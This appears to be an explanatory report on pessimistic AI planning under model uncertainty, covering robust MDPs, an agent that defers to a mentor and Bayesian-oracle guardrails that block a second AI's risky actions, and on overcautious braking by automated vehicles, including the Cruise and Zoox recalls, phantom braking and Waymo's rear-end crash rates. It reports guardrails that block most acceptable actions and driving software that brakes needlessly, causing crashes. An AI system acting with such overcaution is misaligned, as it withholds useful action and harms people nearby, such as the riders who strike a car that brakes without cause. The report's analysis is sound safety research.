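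The proof requires, roughly, that no mistake permanently cuts the system off from good states. Wang and Si construct a case where this condition fails and every policy keeps losing at a constant rate. Their method therefore suits recoverable losses, such as a delivery business losing money for a week, better than irreversible ones, such as a car killing someone.

### How large should the set be?

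Designers who can judge how plausible each model is can use those judgments to build the set. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, add models to the set, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. If the nominal model at the dark junction has a probability of 90 percent and the worst model 10 percent, the car crosses when β is 85 percent, because the set contains only the nominal model, but waits when β is 95 percent, because the set then contains both.

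A percentile criterion behaves much the same way. It ranks actions by the level that the true risk has a chosen probability of not exceeding. Crossing has a risk of 0.001 at the 80th percentile and 0.02 at the 95th. With both methods, a small change in the cut-off can change the plan abruptly. As in the earlier choice between two chemicals, the average risk is what matters, and it is 0.0029 for crossing and 0.0179 for waiting.

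Designers can also choose the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an action does than the best one available under the same model. Crossing has a maximum regret of 0.0021, compared with 0.0169 for waiting, so this criterion favours crossing. It can also avoid the mistake in the lorry example. If the set includes models with no storm, one storm and two storms, the direct road's maximum regret is about 0.01, compared with 0.03 for the detour. But the result still depends on the most extreme models in the set. If the worst model put the risk of crossing the junction above 0.035, the criterion would favour waiting.

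None of these criteria removes the need for a margin when data are limited. Ho and colleagues describe protection against poor performance on new data as a main reason for using robust MDPs, and an invented example shows why that protection is needed. Suppose a delivery company has one familiar route with a crash risk of 0.01 per trip and ten new routes, each with a true risk of 0.02. If the company has tried each new route only 50 times, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of them has had no crashes yet. An ordinary planner takes such a route because its estimated risk is zero, which doubles the true risk from 0.01 to 0.02 per trip.

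A robust planner does better here. After 50 trips without a crash, the 95 percent upper limit on the risk is 0.058, so the planner stays on the familiar route. It doesn't need a large uncertainty set, since any upper limit with more than about 40 percent confidence is above 0.01. The margin helps because the planner tends to select routes whose risks the data underestimate, even if the estimates are correct on average.

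If the new routes really have a risk of 0.005, the same caution doubles the risk instead. The robust planner would switch only after 299 trips on them without a crash, but it never makes those trips because it avoids the routes. With a larger set, based on a 99 percent limit, it would need 459 such trips.

Simulations with other kinds of margin also give mixed results. Shah and colleagues' car scored worst when its predictions were widest, while a wide spread around pedestrians helped Serfling and colleagues' robot in dense crowds. An older method plans for the worst possible outcome of each action, however improbable, rather than the worst case among a set of plausible models. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 finding by Gaskett that this extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The method would not help at the dark junction, because both crossing and waiting might end in a crash.

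### Pessimistic agents that ask for help

Because a pessimistic planner avoids the experiences that could correct its estimates, Cohen and Hutter give their learning agent a mentor, which could be a person or an existing policy that the designers trust. At each step, the agent either follows the best plan for the worst model in its set or lets the mentor choose.

To decide whether to defer to its mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random from its current beliefs. It uses them to estimate what the mentor would achieve, and defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers if every plan of its own has a worst-case value of zero. As the agent learns, the probability of deferring tends to zero, and its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's.

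The safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, we can define a second model that is identical to the true one except that all reward stops forever once E occurs. Both models predict the same observations until E occurs, so data gathered before then can't make the second model less plausible relative to the true one. If β is close enough to 1, the second model stays in the set. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor.

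The agent therefore avoids being the first to cause E with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the initial probability of the disaster model divided by w. This works even if nobody has listed E as a danger, which is a real advantage over adding hypothetical hazards one at a time. But the set may have to be enormous. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 95 percent guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long period of watching the mentor first would raise the probability of the true model.

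The proof also applies to harmless and beneficial events, since for each of them there is a model in which it leads to disaster. An agent that has never seen anyone cross at failed traffic lights would avoid crossing there until its mentor did. Once the mentor has crossed and the reward has continued, the data rule out the model in which crossing led to disaster. How much useful behaviour the agent loses therefore depends on how many different things its mentor has done.

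A pessimistic agent can do better than copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of one half. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β. However, the performance result doesn't specify how long the agent will take to reach the guaranteed performance, and the agent takes too much computation to run except with very simple sets of models. The setup also assumes that the mentor answers within the same step. A remote operator may take much longer, and a car needs somewhere safe to wait.

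### Guardrails that refuse risky actions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests a related approach, in which an AI trained to explain the world could estimate the probability that an action planned by another AI will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. However, several theories may fit the data and give very different probabilities of harm.

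Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right. If the experts' estimates are averaged, the others can outvote the one who is right. Bengio and colleagues therefore choose a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, the one with the highest product of current probability and predicted harm. They prove that with enough independent data from a fixed source, the harm predicted by the chosen theory is at least as high as the true risk.

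Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent and predict harm with probabilities of 1, 10 and 90 percent. Multiplying each pair gives 0.007, 0.025 and 0.045. The third product is the largest, so the guardrail uses the third theory and estimates a 90 percent chance of harm. The average across the theories is 7.7 percent. If new data cut the third theory's probability to 1 percent, the second theory has the largest product and the estimate falls to 10 percent.

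A second version covers data that depend on the agent's earlier actions. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest harm estimate among those it keeps. In the example, α = 0.1 keeps the first two theories and α = 0.02 keeps all three. A smaller α means a larger set and more caution.

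Bengio and colleagues tested different values of α in a simulated game with ten slot machines. An unknown pattern, one of 1,024 equally likely at the start, determined each machine's average payout. An agent could play up to 25 times, but a payout above a certain limit made the machine explode and ended the game. The guardrail blocked any machine whose estimated risk of exploding was too high, and blocking all ten also ended the game. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

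With α near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost every action, even when the permitted risk was fairly high, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

An estimate based on the game's rules puts the true explosion risk below 10 percent for slightly more than half of all actions, and below 1 percent for about a quarter. A guardrail that blocks almost everything at a 10 percent limit must therefore be blocking most of the actions that meet that limit. Yet the proof applies only to very small values of α, which must be below 1 in 20,000 for 95 percent confidence in this game. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit this overcaution first among their open questions, and suggest that a mentor could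 help by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

Even a guardrail that used the true risks allowed many explosions when the limit was 10 percent per action. If every action carried exactly that risk, 93 percent of full-length games would end in an explosion. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore sets one limit for single decisions and another for the whole period of use. It measures added risk relative to a system that always refuses, so refusing adds none by definition. Where refusing is itself risky, the paper calls for a separate analysis of the limit and a cautious default action.

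In the slot-machine game, refusing only forfeits reward, but at the dark junction, waiting also carries risk. A guardrail with a limit of 0.01 per action would block the crossing, which has a worst-case risk of 0.02, but allow each step of waiting, which has a risk of 0.002. After nine steps, the car's total risk would be 0.0179. If the nominal model is right, that is almost 18 times the risk of the blocked crossing.

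## When does braking for a doubtful hazard cause a crash?

Other traffic could run into the car waiting at the dark junction. Similarly, a moving car that brakes for a doubtful hazard could be hit by the vehicle behind it. In such a collision, the vehicle in front is called the struck vehicle and the one behind is called the striking vehicle.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), 15 metres apart. The leader makes an emergency stop, braking at 7 metres per second squared. The follower brakes just as hard, but only after its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. To avoid a collision, the follower needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers in that time, which is 22.5 metres. It has only 15, so it hits the leader at about 10 metres per second. If the leader brakes at 3 metres per second squared instead, and the follower still brakes at 7, the two cars never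 come closer than about 9 metres.

The table shows what happens with other reaction times. The speeds are the difference between the two cars' speeds at impact.

| Leader brakes at | Follower reacts in 1 s | Follower reacts in 1.5 s | Follower reacts in 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 12 m to spare | 9 m to spare | 4.5 m to spare |
| 5 m/s² | 6 m to spare | hits at 4 m/s | hits at 9 m/s |
| 7 m/s² | stops bumper to bumper | hits at 10 m/s | hits at 14 m/s |

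Whether the car behind crashes into the one in front depends on how hard the front car brakes and how much this surprises the driver behind. The reason for braking matters only because it can affect how quickly that driver reacts. A driver who sees a pedestrian step off the kerb may start braking before the car in front does, but has no warning of a stop triggered by a shadow. Drivers therefore probably take longer to react to needless braking.

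Gentle braking prevents a collision only if the hazard is far enough ahead. Ignoring any delay before the brakes act, a car travelling at 15 metres per second stops within 16 metres at the hardest rate in the table and 37.5 metres at the gentlest. At the gentlest rate, the car would stop before reaching a child 40 metres ahead but would hit a child 20 metres ahead at about 10 metres per second.

A one-second gap is short, and an insurer might well blame the driver behind. But that driver's injuries still count towards total harm.

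### Hard braking at Cruise

In December 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after three reports of rear-end crashes. In each report, a Cruise car with a safety driver at the wheel had braked hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind. NHTSA also looked into Cruise cars that had stalled in the road.

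Braking is a poor defence against a vehicle approaching from behind. Suppose a motorcyclist is 10 metres behind a car and closing at 5 metres per second. If neither changes speed, they collide in two seconds. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the rider doesn't react, they collide in only 1.2 seconds, and the closing speed at impact rises from 5 to 11 metres per second.

NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, covers 7,632 hard-braking events. NHTSA selected them by measures such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking", so the total may include many stops for real hazards. NHTSA found that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

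That is about one crash for every 760 hard-braking events. The invented example in the section on the decision rule assumed one rear-end crash for every ten. Using Cruise's rate instead and keeping the other numbers the same, braking would reduce total harm whenever the chance of a real hazard was above about 1 in 14,000.

But NHTSA didn't count how many of the events were needless. If a tenth were, and all ten crashes followed needless braking, the crash rate for needless braking is 1 in 76 and the break-even chance rises to about 1 in 1,400. The example also treated a rear-end crash as one twentieth as bad as hitting the hazard, which is too low if the striking vehicle is a bicycle. If the crash is half as bad, the break-even chance rises further, to about 1 in 140. We therefore can't tell from the count of hard-braking events whether Cruise's cars were too cautious.

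In August 2024, Cruise recalled the software on all 1,194 of its US cars. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) describes unexpected braking when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind, and gives three possible causes. The software could wrongly predict where the follower would go. The sensors could become less precise when the follower was very close. The software could also react wrongly to a supposed danger ahead, unrelated to the follower.

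Braking can cause a crash when the software wrongly predicts what another road user will do. For example, it might predict that a cyclist behind the car will pull out and cut in front, and brake to make room. If the cyclist stays behind, the car has braked directly in the cyclist's path.

Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and filed the recall to settle the investigation. It had given NHTSA data that, in its view, showed that its cars very rarely braked unexpectedly, and did so much less often than human drivers. This objection is reasonable as a claim about whether the cars were safer overall than human drivers. But the recall report gives no rates, and a simple count of braking events leaves out their force and timing. Human drivers have a reason to avoid braking hard when someone, such as a cyclist, is close behind, which is when Cruise's fault arose. A better test would compare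 how often other drivers hit automated and ordinary cars from behind.

The number of crashes linked to the fault is a matter of judgement. Cruise identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related to it, while NHTSA identified ten.

Cruise changed its perception, prediction and planning software during 2023 and early 2024, and data it gave NHTSA showed that hard braking had become less common. If better perception caused much of the drop, Cruise may have reduced the harm from braking without making its cars less careful. To be sure that total harm fell, we'd also need to know whether the updated cars hit more people in front of them.

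### Zoox and the riders behind

Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, had similar crashes in April 2024. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024) describes two in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Zoox test car after it braked suddenly. Both cars were Toyota Highlanders driving autonomously in daylight, and both crashes caused minor injuries.

The first crash happened in Las Vegas on 24 April. According to Zoox, its software braked too hard for a cyclist alongside, just as a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. Shepardson and Sophia of Reuters report that the fault occurred when the car's traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent pedestrian crossing. Braking at that moment is especially surprising because a driver behind expects the car in front to pull away.

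The second crash came four days later in San Francisco. A motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind the Zoox car and crossed from the left side of the car's lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car. The recall also addresses hard braking when cyclists approach quickly from behind.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) reports four collisions in total. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. In March 2025, Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles, saying it may have "reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard" in the situation with the cyclist.

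Zoox had argued that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were unlikely and the crashes were not severe. This limits how much harm the braking could have done, but doesn't justify it. In San Francisco the predicted collision wasn't going to happen, so braking had no benefit that could justify even a small risk. In Las Vegas the cyclist was real and some slowing may have been sensible, but the vehicle braked too hard.

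Zoox put temporary measures in place the day after each crash and finished updating its software in November 2024. It told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred and that neither had ever occurred on its driverless test vehicles. The lack of recurrence is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the fix worked. Two such crashes within four days were probably partly bad luck, so fewer were likely to follow even without the fix.

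### Phantom braking in ordinary cars

Many ordinary cars can also brake by themselves while a human drives or supervises. Automatic braking with no real hazard ahead is called phantom braking. NHTSA investigated it in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022, after drivers complained that their cars slowed suddenly under cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 25,900 cars with at least one reported incident and identifies no collisions. Typically, a car on a fast road slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars stayed in their lanes.

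The same physics helps to explain why there were no crashes. Suppose a Tesla slows by 15 mph over two seconds and then holds its speed. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes hard, the gap shrinks by about 6.5 metres. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a one-second gap is 30 metres, so there is still plenty of room. If the Tesla instead slows by 20 mph in one second, the most abrupt combination of the typical figures, the gap shrinks by nearly 15 metres, and a tailgating driver might crash.

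Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates to address the problem in early 2022. But complaints also followed publicity about a recall and the investigation itself, so they are a poor measure of how often cars braked. NHTSA says that closing the case is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

The Honda complaints are more worrying because some describe crashes. They concern automatic emergency braking, which is meant to brake hard when a collision is close. By April 2024, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints about CR-Vs and Accords from the 2017 to 2022 model years, with 31 alleging a crash and 50 an injury. Reports from all sources included 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. If those counts are right, at least 46 of the injury incidents didn't involve a crash, so the braking itself may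 have hurt people inside the cars.

A second investigation covers about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport cars. In January 2025, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, after 475 reports that included three alleged crashes (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025). The CR-V and Accord investigation had reached the same stage in 2024, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have closed either one.

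In July 2026, Honda announced a software update for some older Accords and CR-Vs, calling it a product update rather than a recall. The first version of *Product Update* (2026) warned that "software programming issues" could make the cars slow unexpectedly. A week later, Honda replaced that warning with a statement that the update would "enhance driver experience" by changing when and how strongly the cars slow.

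Honda has also won a jury trial over the braking system. According to the Miami Herald, the company said the allegations didn't reflect how the system commonly performs, while some owners said they had stopped driving their cars. Both could be true, since a system that works well on most trips can still badly frighten a few drivers.

### How many crashes does emergency braking prevent?

The harm from false alarms has to be weighed against the crashes that emergency braking prevents. Much of the evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a joint project of carmakers and NHTSA. The partnership's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 US states.

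Vehicles with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle in front 49 percent less often than vehicles without it. The reduction was 55 percent for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 42 percent for those with serious or fatal injuries. The overall reduction rose from 45.5 percent for 2015–17 models to 51.6 percent for 2021–23 models. Pedestrian emergency braking had a much smaller benefit, reducing frontal injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by 8.5 percent.

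These estimates would overstate the benefit of emergency braking if phantom braking caused more crashes from behind. PARTS used the number of times other drivers hit each group of vehicles from behind as a stand-in for how much that group was on the road. Suppose vehicles without emergency braking hit a vehicle in front 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, while vehicles with it do so 51 times. The method then gives a reduction of 49 percent. But if phantom braking caused 10 percent more crashes from behind, the second ratio would be 51 to 110, and the reduction would appear to be 54 percent.

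PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) checks for this problem by using the distance each vehicle travelled. It has mileage for 8.6 million vehicles, from one small SUV model and one pickup model per manufacturer. Dividing its crash counts by its mileage gives these rates per billion miles:

| Vehicles | Hit the vehicle in front | Hit from behind |
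|---|---|---|
| With emergency braking | 91 | 388 |
| Without emergency braking | 220 | 443 |

After adjusting for model year, state and a few other differences, PARTS found that emergency braking cut crashes into the vehicle in front by 50 percent (95 percent confidence interval 47 to 53 percent). Other drivers also hit the equipped vehicles from behind 6 percent less often (1 to 10 percent). A version of the analysis that treated each vehicle separately gave a wider interval for crashes from behind, from 14 percent fewer to 3 percent more.

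Even a 3 percent increase would add only about 13 crashes per billion miles, while emergency braking prevents about 110. Phantom braking could still have caused some cars to be hit from behind, but there is no sign that it offset much of the benefit.

The comparison is imperfect because PARTS couldn't adjust for drivers' ages or the roads they used, and its data showed only whether a vehicle had emergency braking, not whether the driver had left it on. The larger study counted only front-to-rear crashes between two vehicles, so it would leave out a pile-up that started with a false alarm.

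If each of the 295,000 cars in the second Honda investigation covers 10,000 miles a year and its emergency braking works as well as the average, the system prevents roughly 300 crashes a year. The reports that NHTSA reviewed alleged three crashes from false braking in total. Some such crashes surely went unreported, but the reports would have to omit nearly all of them for false braking to cause more crashes than the system prevents.

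This doesn't mean that cars should brake equally hard on weaker evidence, because emergency braking systems generally wait until a collision is close, when the hazard is fairly likely to be real. But making a car slower to brake can also be dangerous, as Uber's fatal crash in 2018 showed.

### False detections, inflated predictions and late followers

A car may brake unnecessarily because it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, or because it correctly detects a motorcyclist but wrongly predicts a collision. Extra safety margins can make such predictions worse. Sometimes the car is right to brake and the driver behind fails to stop in time. All three kinds of crash can look identical in a police report, but better sensors would mainly help with the shadow, and better predictions with the motorcyclist. If the car was right to brake, changing the software to brake less could endanger the person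 in front.

The Tesla records suggest false detection. In many of the complaints, drivers described sunny conditions with shadows on the road and no vehicle ahead that could have triggered the braking. NHTSA also found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. The Honda complaints are harder to interpret, because a complaint alone can't establish whether the driver missed a real hazard. Honda says that some customers may have misunderstood the system, while many owners report that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or called it normal.

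Recall reports give the best evidence of bad predictions, because the company has studied its own data. Zoox's San Francisco crash clearly involved a bad prediction, as did the first cause Cruise named. Cruise's "perceived risk ahead" could mean either a false detection or an overestimate of a real danger.

Companies also judge for themselves whether their cars were right to brake. In a crash report, Zoox (2025) says that a cyclist on an electric bike veered in front of one of its cars at a San Francisco junction, and that the car "appropriately braked hard" but couldn't avoid contact. This may well be correct, but it is the company's own assessment. Official crash reports can also omit relevant cases, since one of the four Zoox collisions didn't meet the federal reporting criteria.

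None of these records shows whether engineers deliberately inflated the uncertainty. Zoox's software might have been overcautious because engineers added a margin, or because its nominal model was already too cautious, as in Shah and colleagues' simulation.

An investigator with the car's sensor recordings and software could rerun the planner on the same few seconds without the added margins. If the car no longer brakes, the margins caused the braking. To judge whether they also caused the crash, the investigator would need the following vehicle's speed, distance and reaction time, and would have to check whether the car could have driven on without hitting anyone.

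## Are automated vehicles hit from behind more often than human drivers?

The recalls at Cruise and Zoox show that overcautious braking can lead to a rear-end crash. But comparing how often automated and human-driven cars are hit from behind requires the number of crashes per mile driven. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the main operator that publishes enough mileage for this. Other drivers seem to rear-end its cars about as often as they rear-end human-driven cars, or somewhat less often.

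### Where the belief came from

Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated cars to report their crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) describes a 2017 study by Favarò and colleagues of the reports filed up to March 2017. In most of the crashes, another vehicle had run into the back of the automated car, usually at or near zero speed. The California State Assembly's briefing for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), cites later research in which 58 percent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

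The companies had to report crashes with any damage at all, while human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if the damage exceeds about $1,000. These numbers alone therefore don't show that automated cars brake in ways other drivers can't anticipate. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reports that Waymo had 63 crashes in 4.1 million test miles between 2015 and 2019, or 15 per million miles. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo has since operated have about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles. Comparing the two rates without accounting for the different reporting rules would make Waymo's cars look nearly four times as likely to crash.

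The test cars also rarely ran into anyone else. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board. It lists one collision in which a Waymo car hit the vehicle in front, and that collision was simulated. If a car never hit anything, its crash record would consist entirely of other road users hitting it, and rear-end crashes would probably make up much of that record however smoothly the car drove.

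### A larger share of fewer crashes

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which aimed to judge automated vehicles and human drivers by the same standard. The researchers started with the crash reports that NHTSA has required from automated-vehicle companies since 2021 and removed duplicates, leaving 977 incidents up to the end of 2024. They read the company's description of each incident and excluded any that happened off public roads, with a human driving, or without a real crash, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car.

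For each of the remaining 736 crashes, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. Two of them had to agree, and if no two did, all three discussed the case. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

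Waymo's driverless cars had covered 50 million miles by then, compared with 222 billion for human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways. The table applies the human crash rates to Waymo's mileage.

| Crashes in 50 million miles | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
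| Hit from behind | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

The last two rows cover only two-vehicle crashes. The expected number is the same in both rows because each crash has one vehicle that hits and one that gets hit.

Per mile, other drivers ran into Waymos from behind 40 percent less often than they ran into human-driven vehicles. These crashes still make up a larger share of Waymo's total (20 percent, or 13 of 64) than of the human total (11 percent), because Waymo's rate of other crashes is even further below the human rate. Jang finds a similar pattern in driverless crashes across all companies. A much smaller share of them than of human crashes involved a single vehicle or a vehicle turning across another's path.

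The interval for being hit from behind runs from 0.35 to 1.03. It just includes 1, the value at which automated vehicles and human drivers would be hit equally often, but most of it lies below 1, which suggests a lower rate for automated vehicles.

The result also depends on which crashes the researchers judged reportable. Across all companies, they judged 209 of 262 front-to-rear crashes too minor to report. If they had counted nine more crashes in which someone hit a driverless Waymo from behind, Waymo's rate would have matched the human one. But they may already have counted some crashes that nobody would have reported if humans had been driving both cars, since police were involved in only 68 percent of the crashes they marked "yes" and 42 percent of those they marked "maybe".

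Another problem is that the companies write the descriptions. Jang used a language model to identify, from similar reports, which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only 7. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but the same slant could make Waymo's ratio of 0.09 for hitting the vehicle in front too low.

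Teoh and colleagues also put every crash with a cyclist or motorcyclist in a separate category, whatever the direction of impact, so the 0.60 figure excludes the kind of crash that led to the Zoox recall. Waymo's cars had one reportable crash with a motorcyclist and three with cyclists, too few to compare with human drivers.

### How much of Waymo's improvement comes from behind?

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company adjusts the human crash rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. The totals for all crash types below are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

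| Crashes up to June 2026 | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, all types | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |
| Any injury, front-to-rear | 88 | 169 | −48% |
| Any airbag deployed, all types | about 80 | about 437 | −82% |
| Any airbag deployed, front-to-rear | 34 | 57 | −41% |

Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Again, their share is higher even though their rate is lower, because other injury crashes fell more. This makes sense because a car has less control over whether another vehicle hits it.

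Waymo's 48 percent figure combines crashes in which its car hit the vehicle in front with crashes in which another vehicle hit its car from behind. A rough calculation can separate them. About half of the 169 expected crashes, or 85, should be hits from behind. If Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front at 9 percent of the human rate, as Teoh and colleagues found, they did so in about 8 of the 88 actual crashes. That leaves about 80 hits from behind, slightly fewer than the 85 expected. The same calculation for airbag crashes gives 31 hits from behind, compared with an expected 28 or 29.

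So almost all of the 48 percent could come from Waymo's cars hitting other vehicles less often. The estimate is imprecise because the 9 percent is based on two crashes. If the true figure were 37 percent, the upper end of the interval, Waymo's cars would have hit the vehicle in front in about 31 injury crashes, and other drivers would have hit Waymo's cars from behind in 57, a third fewer than expected.

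Injury counts also favour Waymo because its cars are often empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody in them, so only the people in the other vehicle could get hurt. The airbag figures are a better guide to how often serious rear impacts happen, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Those figures don't show that Waymo has reduced these impacts.

An earlier, similar analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), sorted crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven groups. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent less frequent than in the human benchmark, and five other groups also showed statistically significant reductions. Front-to-rear injury crashes showed no significant reduction, and no group showed a significant increase. In the newer analysis,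 which covers almost five times the mileage, the front-to-rear reduction is also significant.

### Crashes that never touch the automated car

Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, even if its braking caused them. Suppose a Waymo brakes hard for a shadow. The driver behind stops just in time, but a third car runs into the second. That crash isn't counted, and neither is one in which the driver behind swerves around the Waymo and hits a cyclist.

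Waymo has a fair reason for leaving out crashes in which its car was not touched. Police records don't list untouched vehicles, so counting these crashes would hold Waymo to a stricter standard than human drivers. But leaving them out is fair only if Waymo's cars and human drivers cause them equally often, and a car that brakes for doubtful hazards might cause more. If it does, the published rate omits the extra harm, which falls on people outside the car.

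NHTSA's reporting order has covered some crashes that an automated car contributed to without being touched. But such a crash gets reported only if the company knows about it and someone connects it with the company's car. If the car drove on, the company may never hear about a collision two vehicles back.

These missing crashes are very unlikely to cancel Waymo's overall benefit. To do that, its cars would have to cause 841 more injury crashes among other vehicles than human-driven cars do over the same distance. The missing crashes matter much more when comparing only hits from behind. In the rough calculation above, Waymo's cars had about 80 such injury crashes where 85 were expected, so half a dozen extra crashes among the vehicles behind would erase the difference.

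A Waymo that has stopped in a traffic lane does count if somebody runs into it. Jang's results suggest that the effects of such stops may show up more clearly in sideswipes than in rear-end crashes. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car was stationary at impact 65 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for human-driven vehicles. Other drivers may be misjudging the space as they pass a car that has stopped where they didn't expect it. Still, Waymo's sideswipe rate in the IIHS study was 77 percent below the human rate, so such crashes can't be very common.

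### Do the results apply to other companies?

Cruise's crash record is one reason to think automated vehicles might not be hit from behind more often than human drivers. In the IIHS study, front-to-rear crashes made up 17 percent of Cruise's reportable driverless crashes, compared with 30 percent of Waymo's. By that measure, Cruise had less of a problem with rear-end crashes than Waymo did, even though Cruise recalled its cars over hard braking.

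Front-to-rear crashes made up a smaller share of Cruise's crashes than of Waymo's, but they may have been more frequent per mile. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares early driverless operations in San Francisco. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles, while Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot programme and 63.9 in its later commercial service. If Cruise's reportable crashes were also about four times as frequent as Waymo's, its front-to-rear crashes were more than twice as frequent. This is a rough estimate, because the San Francisco rates include very minor contacts and Cruise had driven less than a million miles.

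Jang compares how often automated cars hit the vehicle in front with how often they are hit from behind, which avoids the need for mileage data. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. Excluding Waymo, the ratio was one to seven, but the interval was wide enough to include almost one to two.

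A low ratio could mean that automated cars are good at avoiding the vehicle in front, or that they brake so abruptly that other drivers hit them from behind. Jang acknowledges this ambiguity but sees no sign of abrupt braking in the data, because automated cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact in 52 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent for human-driven cars. This is weak evidence, because a car hit while braking hard is often still moving, so abrupt braking could also lower the stationary share.

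Waymo's results vary between cities. Its overall crash rate in the IIHS study was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent below it in San Francisco and 3 percent above it in Austin, where Waymo had only two reportable crashes in about half a million miles. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for other companies or for places where Waymo does not yet operate.

### Why California stopped counting disengagements

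For years, the other public measure of how well automated cars drove was the number of disengagements, or switches to human control during testing. Under California's 2018 rules, companies had to file a yearly report of their test miles and the cause of each disengagement. They didn't have to report disengagements in permitted commercial service, so the counts became less useful as driverless taxis spread.

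The distance cars cover between disengagements is an unreliable way to rank companies, because it depends partly on when each company tells its test drivers to take over. Two companies with identical software could report very different figures. One might tell its drivers to take over near every school and building site, and they would do so once every 1,000 miles. The other might tell them to wait until a collision looks likely, and they would take over once every 20,000 miles. The first company would look 20 times worse, although its tests would probably be safer for the people around the car. A company can also lower its count by testing on easier roads.

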